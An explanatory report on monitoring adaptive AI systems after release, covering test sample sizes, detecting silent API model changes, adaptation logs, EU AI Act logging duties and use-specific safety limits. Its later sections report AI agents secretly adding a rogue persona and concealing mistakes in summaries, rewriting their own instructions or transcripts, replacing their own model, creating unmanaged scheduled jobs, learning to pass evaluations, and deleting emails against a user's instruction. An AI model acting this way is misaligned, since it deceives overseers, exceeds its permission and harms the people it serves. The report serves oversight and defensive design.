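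The standard lets the vendor define the metrics, run the checks, review the results and record its own status. The vendor can instead give an independent body access to the results. ETSI also describes a "living certificate", which a certification body's software could renew or revoke automatically as new evidence arrived. Stakeholders are supposed to approve the measurement plan at the start and again after significant changes. This would be a useful check on a vendor that chose metrics it was sure to pass, provided the stakeholders understood what the metrics left out.

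The standard suggests giving the developer access to everything, the organisation operating the system access to dashboards and alerts, and the people it affects access to public summaries. A retailer might therefore learn that its hiring tool had failed a check without seeing the evidence. For products built on another company's model, the standard lets the model's supplier publish its own status in a form that the vendor's software reads automatically. A hiring tool's vendor could then learn that the underlying model had failed an assessment, as long as the supplier took part.

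### How many tests a clean record requires

The strength of the evidence that a model meets a limit such as 0.5% depends on the number of tests. Suppose a developer sends its model *n* malware requests and it refuses them all. If the true failure rate were *p*, the probability of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is plausible at the usual 95% level solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

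| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time for a person to check them at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 | 50,000 hours |

Software can do most of the grading, though it also makes mistakes. A single failure among the tests raises the number needed from 30,000 to about 47,000. The tests must also be independent and resemble real use. A developer that rewords 100 requests 300 times each gets 30,000 results but learns much less than the formula suggests, because a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse most of the others. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may still be too high, since at that rate Cursor's Tab, which handles 400 million requests a day, would fail 40,000 times a day.

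The standard's other worked example shows the same problem with a rate above zero. An assistant that summarises customer-support requests must not reveal personal data in more than 0.5% of its outputs and log entries. The measured rate is 0.3%, so the system passes, but the example doesn't give the sample size. If the company had scanned 1,000 outputs and found three leaks, the true rate could plausibly be almost 0.8%. The company would need to scan about 4,000 outputs and find 12 leaks to be reasonably confident that the rate was below the limit. The scanner can also miss leaks. If it caught only half of them, the true rate would be 0.6%, above the limit, even if the sample were perfectly representative.

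Small changes take more trials to establish than large ones. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates that ruling out a rise from 45% to 46% takes at least 22,942 trials on average, with fairly strict limits on error. The number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so a rise of 0.1 points would take roughly 100 times as many. The steps in the calculation for Composer's 144 versions were this small, but the total fall of 14 points is easy to detect. If the refusal rate had dropped from 95% to 81%, testing the first and last versions about 100 times each would usually reveal it.

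### How an update makes test results out of date

The 3/*n* bound applies only to the version that the developer tested. The simulated customer-service agent's safety collapsed at about round 60, so no number of clean tests at round 30 would have shown how it would behave at round 70.

Repeating all the tests after every update would mean running 100 a minute, day and night, for a product that changes every five hours and needs 30,000 tests per version. A developer who skips tests because an update is small needs evidence that little has changed, since the models in Absolute Zero lost some of their caution by practising harmless exercises. Running a few hundred tests on every version and the full set less often would take less computing and still catch large failures quickly, but rare failures could go unnoticed between full tests.

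Deliberate attacks make the problem worse. Singh proves that no finite test can rule out an attacker who waits until a system is certified before interfering with it.

### When the system learns from its tests

Testing a system repeatedly can also change it. The Oxford Initiative points out that a model that learns from all its conversations also learns from those with evaluators, and may learn to pass evaluations rather than to be safe.

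Suppose evaluators send CodeBot the same 160 malware instructions every week through an ordinary account and rate each refusal highly. CodeBot would learn to refuse those instructions. Meanwhile, ordinary users would continue to reward it for complying with casually worded harmful requests. The weekly score would stay high while CodeBot refused fewer of those requests. An agent with a memory could reach the same result without training by writing notes on the test questions. The repeated banking requests in Tablan and colleagues' experiment probably raised capability scores in a similar way.

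The simplest precaution is to test a copy of the system with learning switched off, and then delete the copy. This is easy for developers that run one central model, but harder if each user has a separate version, because the developer would have to copy private memories to test them. A customer that reaches the model over the internet usually can't copy it, and has to ask the supplier to keep its test conversations out of training. Evaluators can also write new questions for each round, but part of any change in the score may come from the questions being harder or easier.

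Tests can become less reliable when a developer uses them to choose between versions, even if it keeps them out of the training data. Suppose a version that ought to fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a company produces 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Cursor, which can produce more than 100 versions a month, would need to change its tests from time to time or keep some that it doesn't use to decide what to release.

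### Checks a deployer can run on its own cases

A deployer can learn a lot without the developer's help because it knows its own work. A hospital could keep 300 old scans with confirmed diagnoses and run them through its diagnostic tool every month. If the tool hasn't changed, it should give nearly the same answers each time, so the hospital should compare individual answers as well as the total number correct. Suppose the tool gets 276 scans right in both January and February, but 15 answers have changed from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. Accuracy is still 92%, but the tool now makes different mistakes, and doctors who had learned where to double-check it may be looking in the wrong places.

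Such a set can't represent everybody. If a tenth of the hospital's patients belong to a minority, only about 30 of the scans will be theirs, and a single error will change the measured accuracy for that group by more than three percentage points. The set also becomes outdated as the hospital buys new scanners and its patients change. Adding recent cases solves this, though getting a confirmed diagnosis for each one takes time. Rao and colleagues describe the lack of reliable correct answers as one of the main barriers to measuring performance after release, because these answers are often delayed, expensive or unavailable.

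The hospital can supplement the test set with records it already has. A sudden rise in how often doctors overrule the tool is a warning, but a fall is ambiguous, because the tool may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking it. An employer can compare how often its hiring tool shortlists men and women each month, and neither organisation needs to know anything about the model to make these checks.

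### Detecting an unannounced model change

A company that builds on somebody else's model usually sends requests through an API, an interface that lets one company's software use another's. Sometimes even the supplier doesn't realise that the model's answers have changed. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified the faults. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

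Customers can now check for such changes very cheaply. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and some APIs report the logarithms of the highest ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x", requests a one-token reply and records these logarithms. The values fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, so the method averages several replies and tests whether the difference from earlier averages is larger than chance would explain. In laboratory tests it often detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for asking 100 algebra questions each time.

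The researchers then checked 189 endpoints, each a particular model offered by a particular supplier, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or a little under one per endpoint a year. All but three involved models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers asked four suppliers about suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to share details, though one of the latter, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, some of the 37 could be false alarms. The researchers also counted only large, abrupt shifts, so they probably missed gradual ones.

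Some monitoring methods need the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, but only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many suppliers, reported them. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), therefore presents a method that needs only the model's replies. Customers can usually set an API to give the most probable token every time. Even then, for a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations in the supplier's computers decide which one appears. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, and the same token then appears every time.

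To find these prompts, the researchers send many very short ones three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They choose five, record 50 replies to each as a reference, and then collect three replies to each at every check. If a prompt's two answers are equally likely, three replies agree by chance a quarter of the time. This would happen for all five prompts at once in (1/4)⁵ of checks, or about one in 1,000. A customer that checked every hour would get eight or nine such false alarms a year, so it makes sense to wait for the pattern to persist, as the researchers did.

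They monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. For one of these, the supplier, Together AI, had announced in its public change log that it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. A customer who never read the log would not have known about the switch. Eight changes in 23 days is a much higher rate than the earlier study found, but the sample included only cheap endpoints, and the period was short. In a wider search, the researchers found usable prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints.

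A customer that can run its own copy of an open model can also check whether an API is serving that model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares the API's replies with those of the authentic model, and can reveal that a supplier is using a compressed, retrained or substituted version. The test's queries look like ordinary ones, so a dishonest supplier would find it much harder to recognise them and send only those to the real model than if the customer sent "x" every hour.

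These methods show that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. A harmless software upgrade can trigger an alarm as readily as a new model can. The customer should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to rerun its own test cases. The methods work best for models that are supposed to stay fixed. A product like Composer would trigger an alarm with almost every release, and its users would already know it had changed. A hospital that buys a finished product, rather than access to the model inside it, may have no way to send the model a prompt, in which case its vendor would have to run the test.

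### Obstacles that practitioners report

Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with officials, companies and researchers, and reviewed 87 papers. They sort monitoring by purpose into six kinds:

- whether the system still works as intended
- whether its infrastructure is reliable
- how people interact with it
- whether it is secure
- whether it complies with the rules
- its large-scale effects on people

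People's interactions with AI got more attention in the workshops than in the papers, which may mean researchers have neglected a subject that practitioners worry about.

Many of the difficulties in monitoring come from limited access to information. A hospital's logs could help a developer find a fault, but they contain patients' data, and a developer may have promised its business customers not to look at their logs. Some staff use AI through personal accounts, so their employer doesn't know which systems to monitor. When a product runs across many servers, even its developer can struggle to assemble the logs.

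Cost is another barrier. Comprehensive monitoring takes computing power, especially for agents that work for a long time on one task, and experts, whom many organisations find hard to hire. Human reviewers can't keep pace with a product that gains users quickly. Companies also have weak incentives to monitor, because customers may not pay extra for it and publishing the findings may expose a company to lawsuits or reveal trade secrets. One participant asked why anyone should trust companies to monitor their own compliance.

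Workshop participants also complained that they had no trusted standards to follow. ETSI's standard, published two months before the NIST report, partly addresses this complaint. It covers how a company should organise and document the work, but not which metric would reveal that a coding assistant had become too willing to help criminals. Other questions in the NIST report are more basic, including who should monitor, how often, and who must act on the results.

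The report collects opinions and doesn't count how many deployers monitor their systems, and good figures on this are hard to find. Chauvin and Le Merrer's team wrote in 2025 that outsiders leave model APIs largely unmonitored because of the cost. They cite DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The team's own methods have since removed most of the cost of detecting a change, but not of finding out what the change did.

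A survey that only asked deployers whether they monitor their AI would probably overstate how well they do so. A company that tracks only whether its chatbot is online could truthfully say yes, and so could one that collects satisfaction scores. More useful questions would be whether the organisation has a baseline, when it last compared the system with that baseline, and whether anyone outside the supplier would notice if the model changed.

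## What an adaptation log records

An adaptation log records what changed in a system, when and why it changed, what data was used and who approved the change. A customer can detect roughly when a model changed by sending it the letter "x" every hour, but has to ask the supplier what changed. The supplier can answer only if somebody recorded it.

An adaptation log records the steps by which a system's state changes. In Pacchiardi and colleagues' notation, where a system in state z answers an input x, these are the steps by which z₀ became z₁, z₂ and so on. People sometimes confuse an adaptation log with an event log or a model card. An event log lists what a system did, such as the requests it received (x), the replies it gave and the tools it used. In a model card, a developer describes one version of a model (z at one moment), usually including its training, test results and known limits.

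### Why an event log cannot explain a change

Suppose a customer-service agent refuses a refund on Monday and grants a nearly identical request on Thursday. The event log contains both conversations, but the difference could be due to chance, some detail in the second request or a change in the agent. With thousands of conversations, the company could rule out chance and probably the details of the requests. It still wouldn't know whether the model, the instructions or the memory had changed.

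*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recounts that in May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A complete record of those conversations would contain the strange answers, but nothing in the users' questions would explain them. According to xAI, the cause was a change to the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

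A log that records only the wording of an edit may leave the reason for it unclear. In September 2024, Anthropic added a line to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's instructions telling it never to call supposed news from after its training period unverified or a rumour. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests that Claude may have been confusing people who asked about recent events. The wording is public, but that reason is a guess.

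An event log is much more useful if each line includes the version numbers of the model, instructions and memory in use at the time. An investigator can then look up those versions in the adaptation log.

### The fields of an entry

The table gives the main fields, with an invented entry from 3 March for an online shop's customer-service agent.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The part that changed: weights, memory, tools, instructions or workflow | Memory |
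| Before and after | Identifiers for both versions, and the change itself | Version 211 → 212. Added note 88: "When a parcel is late, offer a refund straight away. Customers rate this highly." |
| Source data | The data behind the change | Conversations 48102, 48377 and 48915 |
| Trigger | The event or reason that led to the change | Nightly summary of conversations with top ratings |
| Author and approver | Who or what made the change, and who allowed it | Written by the agent; no individual approval, under a rule signed by the head of customer service on 10 January |
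| Test results | Comparison with the previous version and with the baseline | 200 stored requests: 2 outcomes differ from version 211, and 9 from the baseline of 10 January |
| Saved version | Where the earlier version is and how long the company will keep it | Version 211, kept until 3 September |

The log should identify each file by an identifier that depends on its contents, such as a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a single character in the file changes. A label such as "latest" does not identify a version, because what it refers to changes over time.

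An adaptation log needs to record who made a change separately from who approved it, because one file can have many writers. OpenClaw, a framework for building agents, keeps an agent's character and memories in text files that the agent rereads at regular intervals. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists four parties that may revise these files: the agent, the subagents it creates, its human owner, and an attacker who steers the agent through hidden instructions in something it reads. If an entry stated only that the file had changed, a reader could not tell an attack from the owner's edit.

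The trigger for a change matters most when somebody later wants to undo it. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) examined how software projects maintain the files that instruct their coding agents. In files for GitHub's Copilot, 48.2% of changes were reactions to problems, while in files for Claude Code, 65.2% accompanied changes elsewhere in the project. The paper advises against adding a rule after every failure without first checking whether the instructions contributed to it. It found that 40.4% of the files had only one recorded change. Some of those files may have been good from the start, and others may be out of date.

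A maintainer needs to know why a rule exists to delete it safely. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model maintains a list of instructions for an assistant whose task has hidden requirements. Each round checks only a random sample of the requirements, so a round without failures is weak evidence that an instruction has become unnecessary. The maintainer's only record of earlier rounds, if it has one, is a set of short notes explaining each instruction. If each round checked 30% of the requirements, there would be a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that five rounds in a row had skipped a particular one, so deleting the matching instruction after five clean rounds would be a considerable risk.

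For the test results, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose measuring the share of stored requests on which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. In the shop's entry this is 2 out of 200, or 1%. A difference may be an improvement, so someone has to look at the cases. The measure also misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. It compares only consecutive versions, so the shop also needs the count against the baseline.

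### Tracing a fault with the log

On 24 March, the shop's accountants notice that the agent paid 70 refunds for late parcels in a week, compared with about 12 a week in February. The shop's policy allows a refund only after the courier confirms that a parcel is lost, and staff find that 60 of the 70 refunds broke this policy. The event log includes the notes the agent retrieved in each conversation. The agent had retrieved note 88 in 51 of the 60 cases and note 95 in the other nine.

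The entry for note 88 leads back to three conversations. In each, the courier had already confirmed the loss, so the refund was correct, but the agent's summary left out that condition. Note 95, dated 15 March, came from a conversation in which the agent had already followed note 88. A team that deleted only note 88 would have kept paying some of the wrong refunds. The test results also show that the nightly check missed the problem because none of the 200 stored requests involved a parcel that was late but not lost.

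The agent might have paid the refunds even without the notes. To check, the team can copy the agent, remove both notes and replay the 60 requests. If the copy refuses most of them, the notes are very likely the cause. With the event log alone, the team could have found note 88, but could not have shown that it came from three legitimate refunds or that note 95 developed from it.

### What EU law requires

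Ordinary customer service isn't a high-risk use, so the shop has no duty under the AI Act to keep any of this. High-risk systems come under the European Commission's *Article 12*, which requires them to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recordings must help identify situations that may create a risk or lead to a substantial modification, and support monitoring by the developer and the deployer. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those systems must be able to record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

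Article 19 requires developers to keep the automatic logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers. Each company has to keep only the logs under its control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. None of these articles applies yet, because they belong to the postponed part of the Act.

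It is less clear whether these duties cover learning itself. Article 12 refers to events and doesn't mention weights, memories or approvals. But a weight update that might take a hiring tool outside the scope of its assessment is surely relevant to identifying a substantial modification, so the better reading is that the tool must be able to log it. The exception for planned learning shouldn't matter here, since nobody can tell without a record whether an update stayed within the plan. Even so, a log entry with only a time and a version number might satisfy the article, and an investigator would learn nothing from it about what data was used, who approved the update or how it was tested.

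The Act's technical documentation fills part of this gap. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) lists the changes that developers must be able to trace there, including new software versions and any pre-planned learning. Under Article 18, developers keep this documentation for ten years, much longer than the logs. This could matter to a job applicant who complains eight months after being rejected by a tool that is retrained weekly. The documentation should still describe how the vendor updated the tool, but the vendor may have deleted the log of what the tool did with her application. For hiring, six months is arguably too short to be "appropriate to the intended purpose", but the Act initially leaves that judgement to the companies.

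### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

The shop had decided that its agent could write notes, but agents can also change themselves in ways that nobody asked for. During tests, an unreleased OpenAI model summarised its progress on a long coding task and added a new persona to the summary, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit*. One line read "You do not answer to corporations or governments". The model then resumed its work without mentioning the addition. OpenAI observed no difference in its behaviour, so someone watching only its actions would have missed the change. In other tests, models added instructions to their summaries to conceal mistakes.

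An agent may also make lasting changes because of how a user words a harmless request. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) analysed 437 harmless requests that led Claude Haiku 4.5 to behave unsafely. In 77 of them (17.6%), the wording demanded a lasting result, such as keeping something up to date. The agent responded by editing start-up settings or creating scheduled jobs that nobody managed afterwards.

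Changes to an agent's notes can be equally persistent. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When any of them wrote a note to its memory file, it loaded that note as an instruction in the next session. Notes in the user's general file were loaded in every project, and deleting the file left copies elsewhere.

An agent could combine these abilities by scheduling a job that edits its own instruction file overnight, and would then follow the new instructions in the morning. A well-documented case of this in everyday use is hard to find. The closest example, which is much weaker evidence, is *Silent Corruption* (Bob, 2026), a blog post written in the name of an autonomous agent. It describes an update that replaced 248 lines of the agent's strategy notes with a single bullet point. Three other systems broke, and hours passed before anyone noticed.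 The version history had recorded the update, but nobody was reading it.

A test by the AI lab Irregular showed that an agent can replace its own model. Irregular asked a coding agent to fix an app that gave wrong answers, without mentioning training. The agent retrained the app's model and deployed the new version, which also changed the model the agent itself ran on, as TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reported.

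An agent that can change its own files should not keep its own log. In the *Ring-0 by Default* tests, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own session transcripts when they ran with safeguards bypassed. All three agents tested accepted correctly formatted forged records as messages from the user, in all eight runs each. A safer design uses separate software, which the agent can't alter, to compare the files before and after each session and write the log entry.

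### Lost sources and unreadable weights

Even an accurate log can make it hard to trace a memory back to its sources. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes summarising as irreversible and often lossy, and notes that merging or tidying memories may overwrite earlier ones. If each note draws on 20 conversations and a weekly summary merges 50 notes, the summary rests on 1,000 conversations. A list of all 1,000 would be accurate but not much help. If the 50 notes are kept, an investigator can find the relevant one and then read its 20 conversations.

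The effects of a change can also move from one component to another. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave an agent running GPT-4.1 mini a self-description that favoured careful answers, then replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive ones. After the agent had built up memories from users who rewarded speed and confidence, Tallam restored the original description. Another model scored how decisive the answers were. The score rose from 2.0 to 7.0 after the edit and the new memories, and fell only to 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the increase remained.

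That test had only five tasks and didn't include an agent that kept the careful description throughout while collecting the same memories, so the memories might have produced the shift without any edit. A larger pilot with two models also found that most of the change remained, but Tallam cautions that any added text might have altered the answers. An entry for restoring an instruction file should at least list the memories that the agent wrote in the meantime.

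With weights, the log can identify exactly which numbers changed and still not reveal what the change means. Tallam proposes a rough score for how hard each component is to govern:

g = μc(1 − r)/(o + 0.05)

Here μ is how often the component changes, c how strongly it affects the rest of the system, r how easily someone can reverse a change and o how easily someone can inspect it, all on a scale from 0 to 1. With Tallam's illustrative values, an agent's self-description scores 1.00 × 0.50 × 0.05/1.05, or about 0.02. Memory scores 0.61 and weights 0.90. The values are guesses, but the ranking is plausible. It suggests that a company logging only edits to the instruction file has covered the component where logging matters least.

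A log entry for a Composer update could name the saved dataset, but the dataset has billions of tokens, too many for a person to read. Test results therefore matter far more in an entry for a weight update than in an entry for a note.

### Personal data that must be deleted

The shop's entry refers to three customers' conversations. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, customers can often demand that a company erase their data. If the log holds the conversations' text, the shop has to remove part of the log. If the log holds only the conversation numbers, the shop can erase a conversation and mark that source as deleted. The shop would still know when and how note 88 arose, but could no longer see that the agent had dropped a condition.

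Restoring a saved version can bring back deleted information. If the shop erased a note containing a customer's home address on 1 April, and a fault on 10 April forced it to restore its memory from a version saved on 20 March, the address would return. The shop therefore needs a list of deletions to repeat after every restoration, and the list must identify the notes without repeating what was in them.

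Deletion is hardest once the data has gone into training. In a test, Irregular planted six invented items in the training data. The new model could reproduce three of them, a password-like key, an email address and a home address, without access to the original data. Because removing a single record from the weights is so hard, Abbas and colleagues propose keeping new facts in memory first and moving only stable patterns into the weights. They also propose rules on who may write to the memory, where each item came from and when it expires.

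*AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, describes the six-month minimum for high-risk systems as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. The AI Act allows data protection law to change that period, but the GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation. A vendor of hiring tools can therefore probably justify keeping its logs for six months, but needs a separate reason to keep personal data in them for longer. The shop has no such legal obligation to justify keeping its logs.

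### More entries than anyone can read

An agent that handles 10,000 conversations a day and writes a note for every 20 produces 500 entries a day. At two minutes each, they take almost 17 hours to read. The shop could send a person only the entries that concern money, safety or permissions, plus a random sample of the rest. Note 88 mentions refunds, so somebody would have read it, but they might have missed the missing condition without opening the conversations. Letting notes expire after, say, 90 days would limit how many the agent relied on at once, but wouldn't reduce the number of new entries. Composer produces only about five entries a day, so a person can easily read them all, but they are hard to understand.

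### Update opacity

Hatherley defined "update opacity" as experts' inability to explain why a new version gives a different output for the same input. In a later paper, from June 2026, Ferrario and Hatherley argue that the explanation may not exist, may exist where the user can't reach it, or may be too technical or too long to use. An adaptation log solves only the first of these problems, so even a perfect log in the developer's files doesn't help a doctor who has never seen it.

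In their example, a system helps doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer them to a specialist centre or wait. After eight months, new scanner software changes the images, so the developer retrains the model. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and borderline recommendations flip more often. Four days later, a junior doctor who doesn't know this follows a recommendation to wait, and the patient deteriorates. The developer can prove that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can prove that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

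Announcing every update would give staff too many notices, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold. The developer measures several properties of the system at release, m(t₀), and after each update, m(tᵢ), and informs users if the distance between the two exceeds a limit ε. For example, an update might raise accuracy from 0.92 to 0.93, the share of over-75s recommended for transfer from 0.30 to 0.38, and the share of night-time cases that raise an alert from 0.10 to 0.13. The absolute differences add up to 0.12, which exceeds a limit of 0.10. If the developer measured only accuracy, the distance would be 0.01 and it would not inform users.

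A short banner would tell doctors that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ. They could tap it to read a summary, and auditors would have access to the full log. Doctors would acknowledge the notice, which would create a record of who was told what. But a hurried tap could shift the blame to the doctor without teaching them anything.

Measuring change from the original release is also a questionable way to decide when to notify users, and the last version they were told about is a better baseline. Doctors get used to the current version, so an update that restored the original behaviour could surprise them, but they would get no notice because the distance from release would be zero. Conversely, a system that changed once and then stayed the same would trigger a notice after every later update. The developer still needs the original version as a baseline for checking safety.

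Patients and rejected job applicants have even less information than doctors, and they have reason to doubt a log that the company keeps itself. The company can make the log tamper-evident by computing each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁), so that altering an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. If the company sends the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every week, the auditor can detect later changes to the entries it covers. The chain can contain fingerprints of the source documents instead of the documents, which lets the company delete personal data without breaking the chain. But the chain can't prove that an entry was true or that the company recorded every change.

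Saved versions let an investigator check what would have happened without the update. The hospital could run the stroke patient's scan through both versions, repeating the test if the answers vary by chance. If the old version recommends transfer and the new one recommends waiting, the update probably made the difference. A patient's family is most likely to ask whether it did, and the test can help answer that even though it doesn't explain the network's reasoning. The developer has to keep the old version and the software it ran on long enough for someone to run the test.

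A company can also slow the changes down. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent that may schedule its own work, but only up to 20 cycles and 500,000 tokens an hour by default, and the operator is notified when each job starts, finishes or fails. These caps limit the agent's work more than its changes, because it could rewrite an instruction file in a single cycle. For a stroke system, a more useful limit would be one update every three months, on a date that staff know in advance. Repairs would also have to wait, though, and three months is a long time to use a model that no longer fits the hospital's scanners. Ferrario and Hatherley reject a complete halt to updates for much the same reason. The developer could make an exception for urgent repairs if it marked each one in the log, so that the hospital could count them.

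## Safety limits for a particular use

A safety boundary is a limit on what a system may do in a particular setting. One example is the rule that a stroke system may change only once every three months, though most boundaries restrict actions rather than updates. For instance, the online shop whose agent overpaid refunds had a policy of refunding a late parcel only after the courier confirmed the loss.

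The agent broke that rule 60 times in a week while still serving its intended purpose of dealing with customers' requests. A system can do a lot of damage while pursuing its purpose. An intervention threshold is the point at which a named person has to act. For example, the head of customer service might have to switch off refunds once the agent had paid 20 in a day. The agent broke the rule with its first wrong refund, but at ten refunds a day it would never have reached that threshold.

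### One model in a hospital, a law firm and a game

According to IMDA, the regulator behind Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, an agent's risk depends on factors such as what it can do, whether anyone can reverse its actions and how independently it works. The same model can therefore need very different limits for different uses.

The safety limits on a language model that sometimes invents plausible details should depend on its use. In a game, a character's invented childhood is part of the fun, and a player who dislikes the story can reload. In a law firm, an invented court ruling could cause a client to lose the case, and the lawyer can't easily withdraw a document once the court has it. In a hospital, an invented drug dose could kill someone. The game's makers can let the model invent details, while the firm might require every citation to match an entry in a legal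 database and the hospital might bar the model from writing doses.

A children's game can have looser limits than a hospital assistant in some respects, but it should probably refuse to discuss overdoses and sexual health, which the assistant has to discuss. The table gives invented examples for five kinds of limit.

| Kind of limit | Hospital | Law firm | Children's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tasks and users | Summarises records for clinical staff | Drafts documents for lawyers, not clients | Plays characters for registered players |
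| Actions needing approval | Any entry in a patient's record | Sending or filing a document | Any purchase, by a parent |
| Data and tools within reach | Records from the user's own ward | One client's files at a time | The game world, with no web access |
| Allowed range of inputs | Adult patients | Legal systems on which the firm tested it | Typed text, no photographs |
| Permitted rate of learning | No change between scheduled updates | Notes stay within one client's case | Remembers a player for 30 days |

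The developer sets some of these limits when it builds the product, by deciding whether the weights can change in use, which settings exist and which inputs it tests. The deployer decides which staff get access, which files and tools to connect and which actions need a signature. The two have to cooperate on inputs. For example, a hospital knows that a patient is nine years old, but it needs the developer to tell it that the tool was tested only on adults. A deployer can usually tighten the developer's limits. If it loosens them, it may be using the system outside its instructions, or may even take on the developer's legal duties.

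Singapore's framework asks organisations to set such boundaries when they plan to use an agent. The ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, also mentions human approval at significant checkpoints and access only to listed services. The framework is guidance, not law. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, also published non-binding advice on agents with partner agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. One of the risks it names is privilege escalation, in which a system gains permissions that nobody meant to give it. A limit on tools therefore has to cover any tool that can grant access to other tools.

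### Four hospital systems and one approved update

A limit that suits one system can fail when several systems feed one another. CERRE gives the example of a hospital that uses four high-risk systems from different vendors, each of which has passed its own assessment:

- System A estimates each patient's risk of death or serious complications before an operation.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients whom System A rates as high-risk.
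- System C watches patients on the ward afterwards and raises an alarm if they get worse. It uses tight alarm limits for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients, so that nurses don't have to deal with constant false alarms.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from System C's estimates.

System A's vendor then recalibrates it on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor declared this kind of change in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But System C may now work less well, although nobody has changed it.

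CERRE gives no figures, but a hypothetical case shows how this could happen. Suppose System C raises an alarm when a high-risk patient's heart rate passes 110 beats a minute, or a low-risk patient's passes 130. The old System A rated an 80-year-old woman as high-risk, and the new one rates her as low-risk. After her operation, her heart rate climbs to 120. Before the update, this would have set off an alarm and brought a nurse, but now it doesn't. Her new rating may well be correct, but System C's vendor tested the looser limit on people whom the old System A rated as low-risk, and few of them were 80. Because of the new rating, System B may also have been less cautious with her anaesthetic, and System D may suggest sending her home early.

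It would help to limit System C to ratings from the version of System A that System C's vendor used in testing, and to use the tight alarm limits for every patient when that version changes. The ward would have more false alarms for a while. Alternatively, the hospital could test the update on past patients' records before accepting it. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients move from high-risk to low-risk, and six of those 60 later deteriorated. If System C's looser limits would have caught only four of the six, the hospital has a good reason to postpone the update, even though six cases are far too few to estimate a rate.

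Only the hospital can run this check. System A's vendor may not know that System C exists, and CERRE finds that the AI Act largely lacks rules on how companies should tell one another about changes. CERRE also finds it unclear who is responsible when the risk comes from combining systems. Because the hospital chose to connect the systems, it seems reasonable to expect it to test the connections, provided that System A's vendor announces updates early enough and keeps the old version running while the hospital tests.

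### The agent that lost its instruction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent built on OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent deleted hundreds of messages. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop.

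Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches the limit, the software replaces the conversation with a summary for the agent to work from. Yue had used the same set-up for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction. She wasn't sure this was the whole explanation, because she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files and thought she might have missed one.

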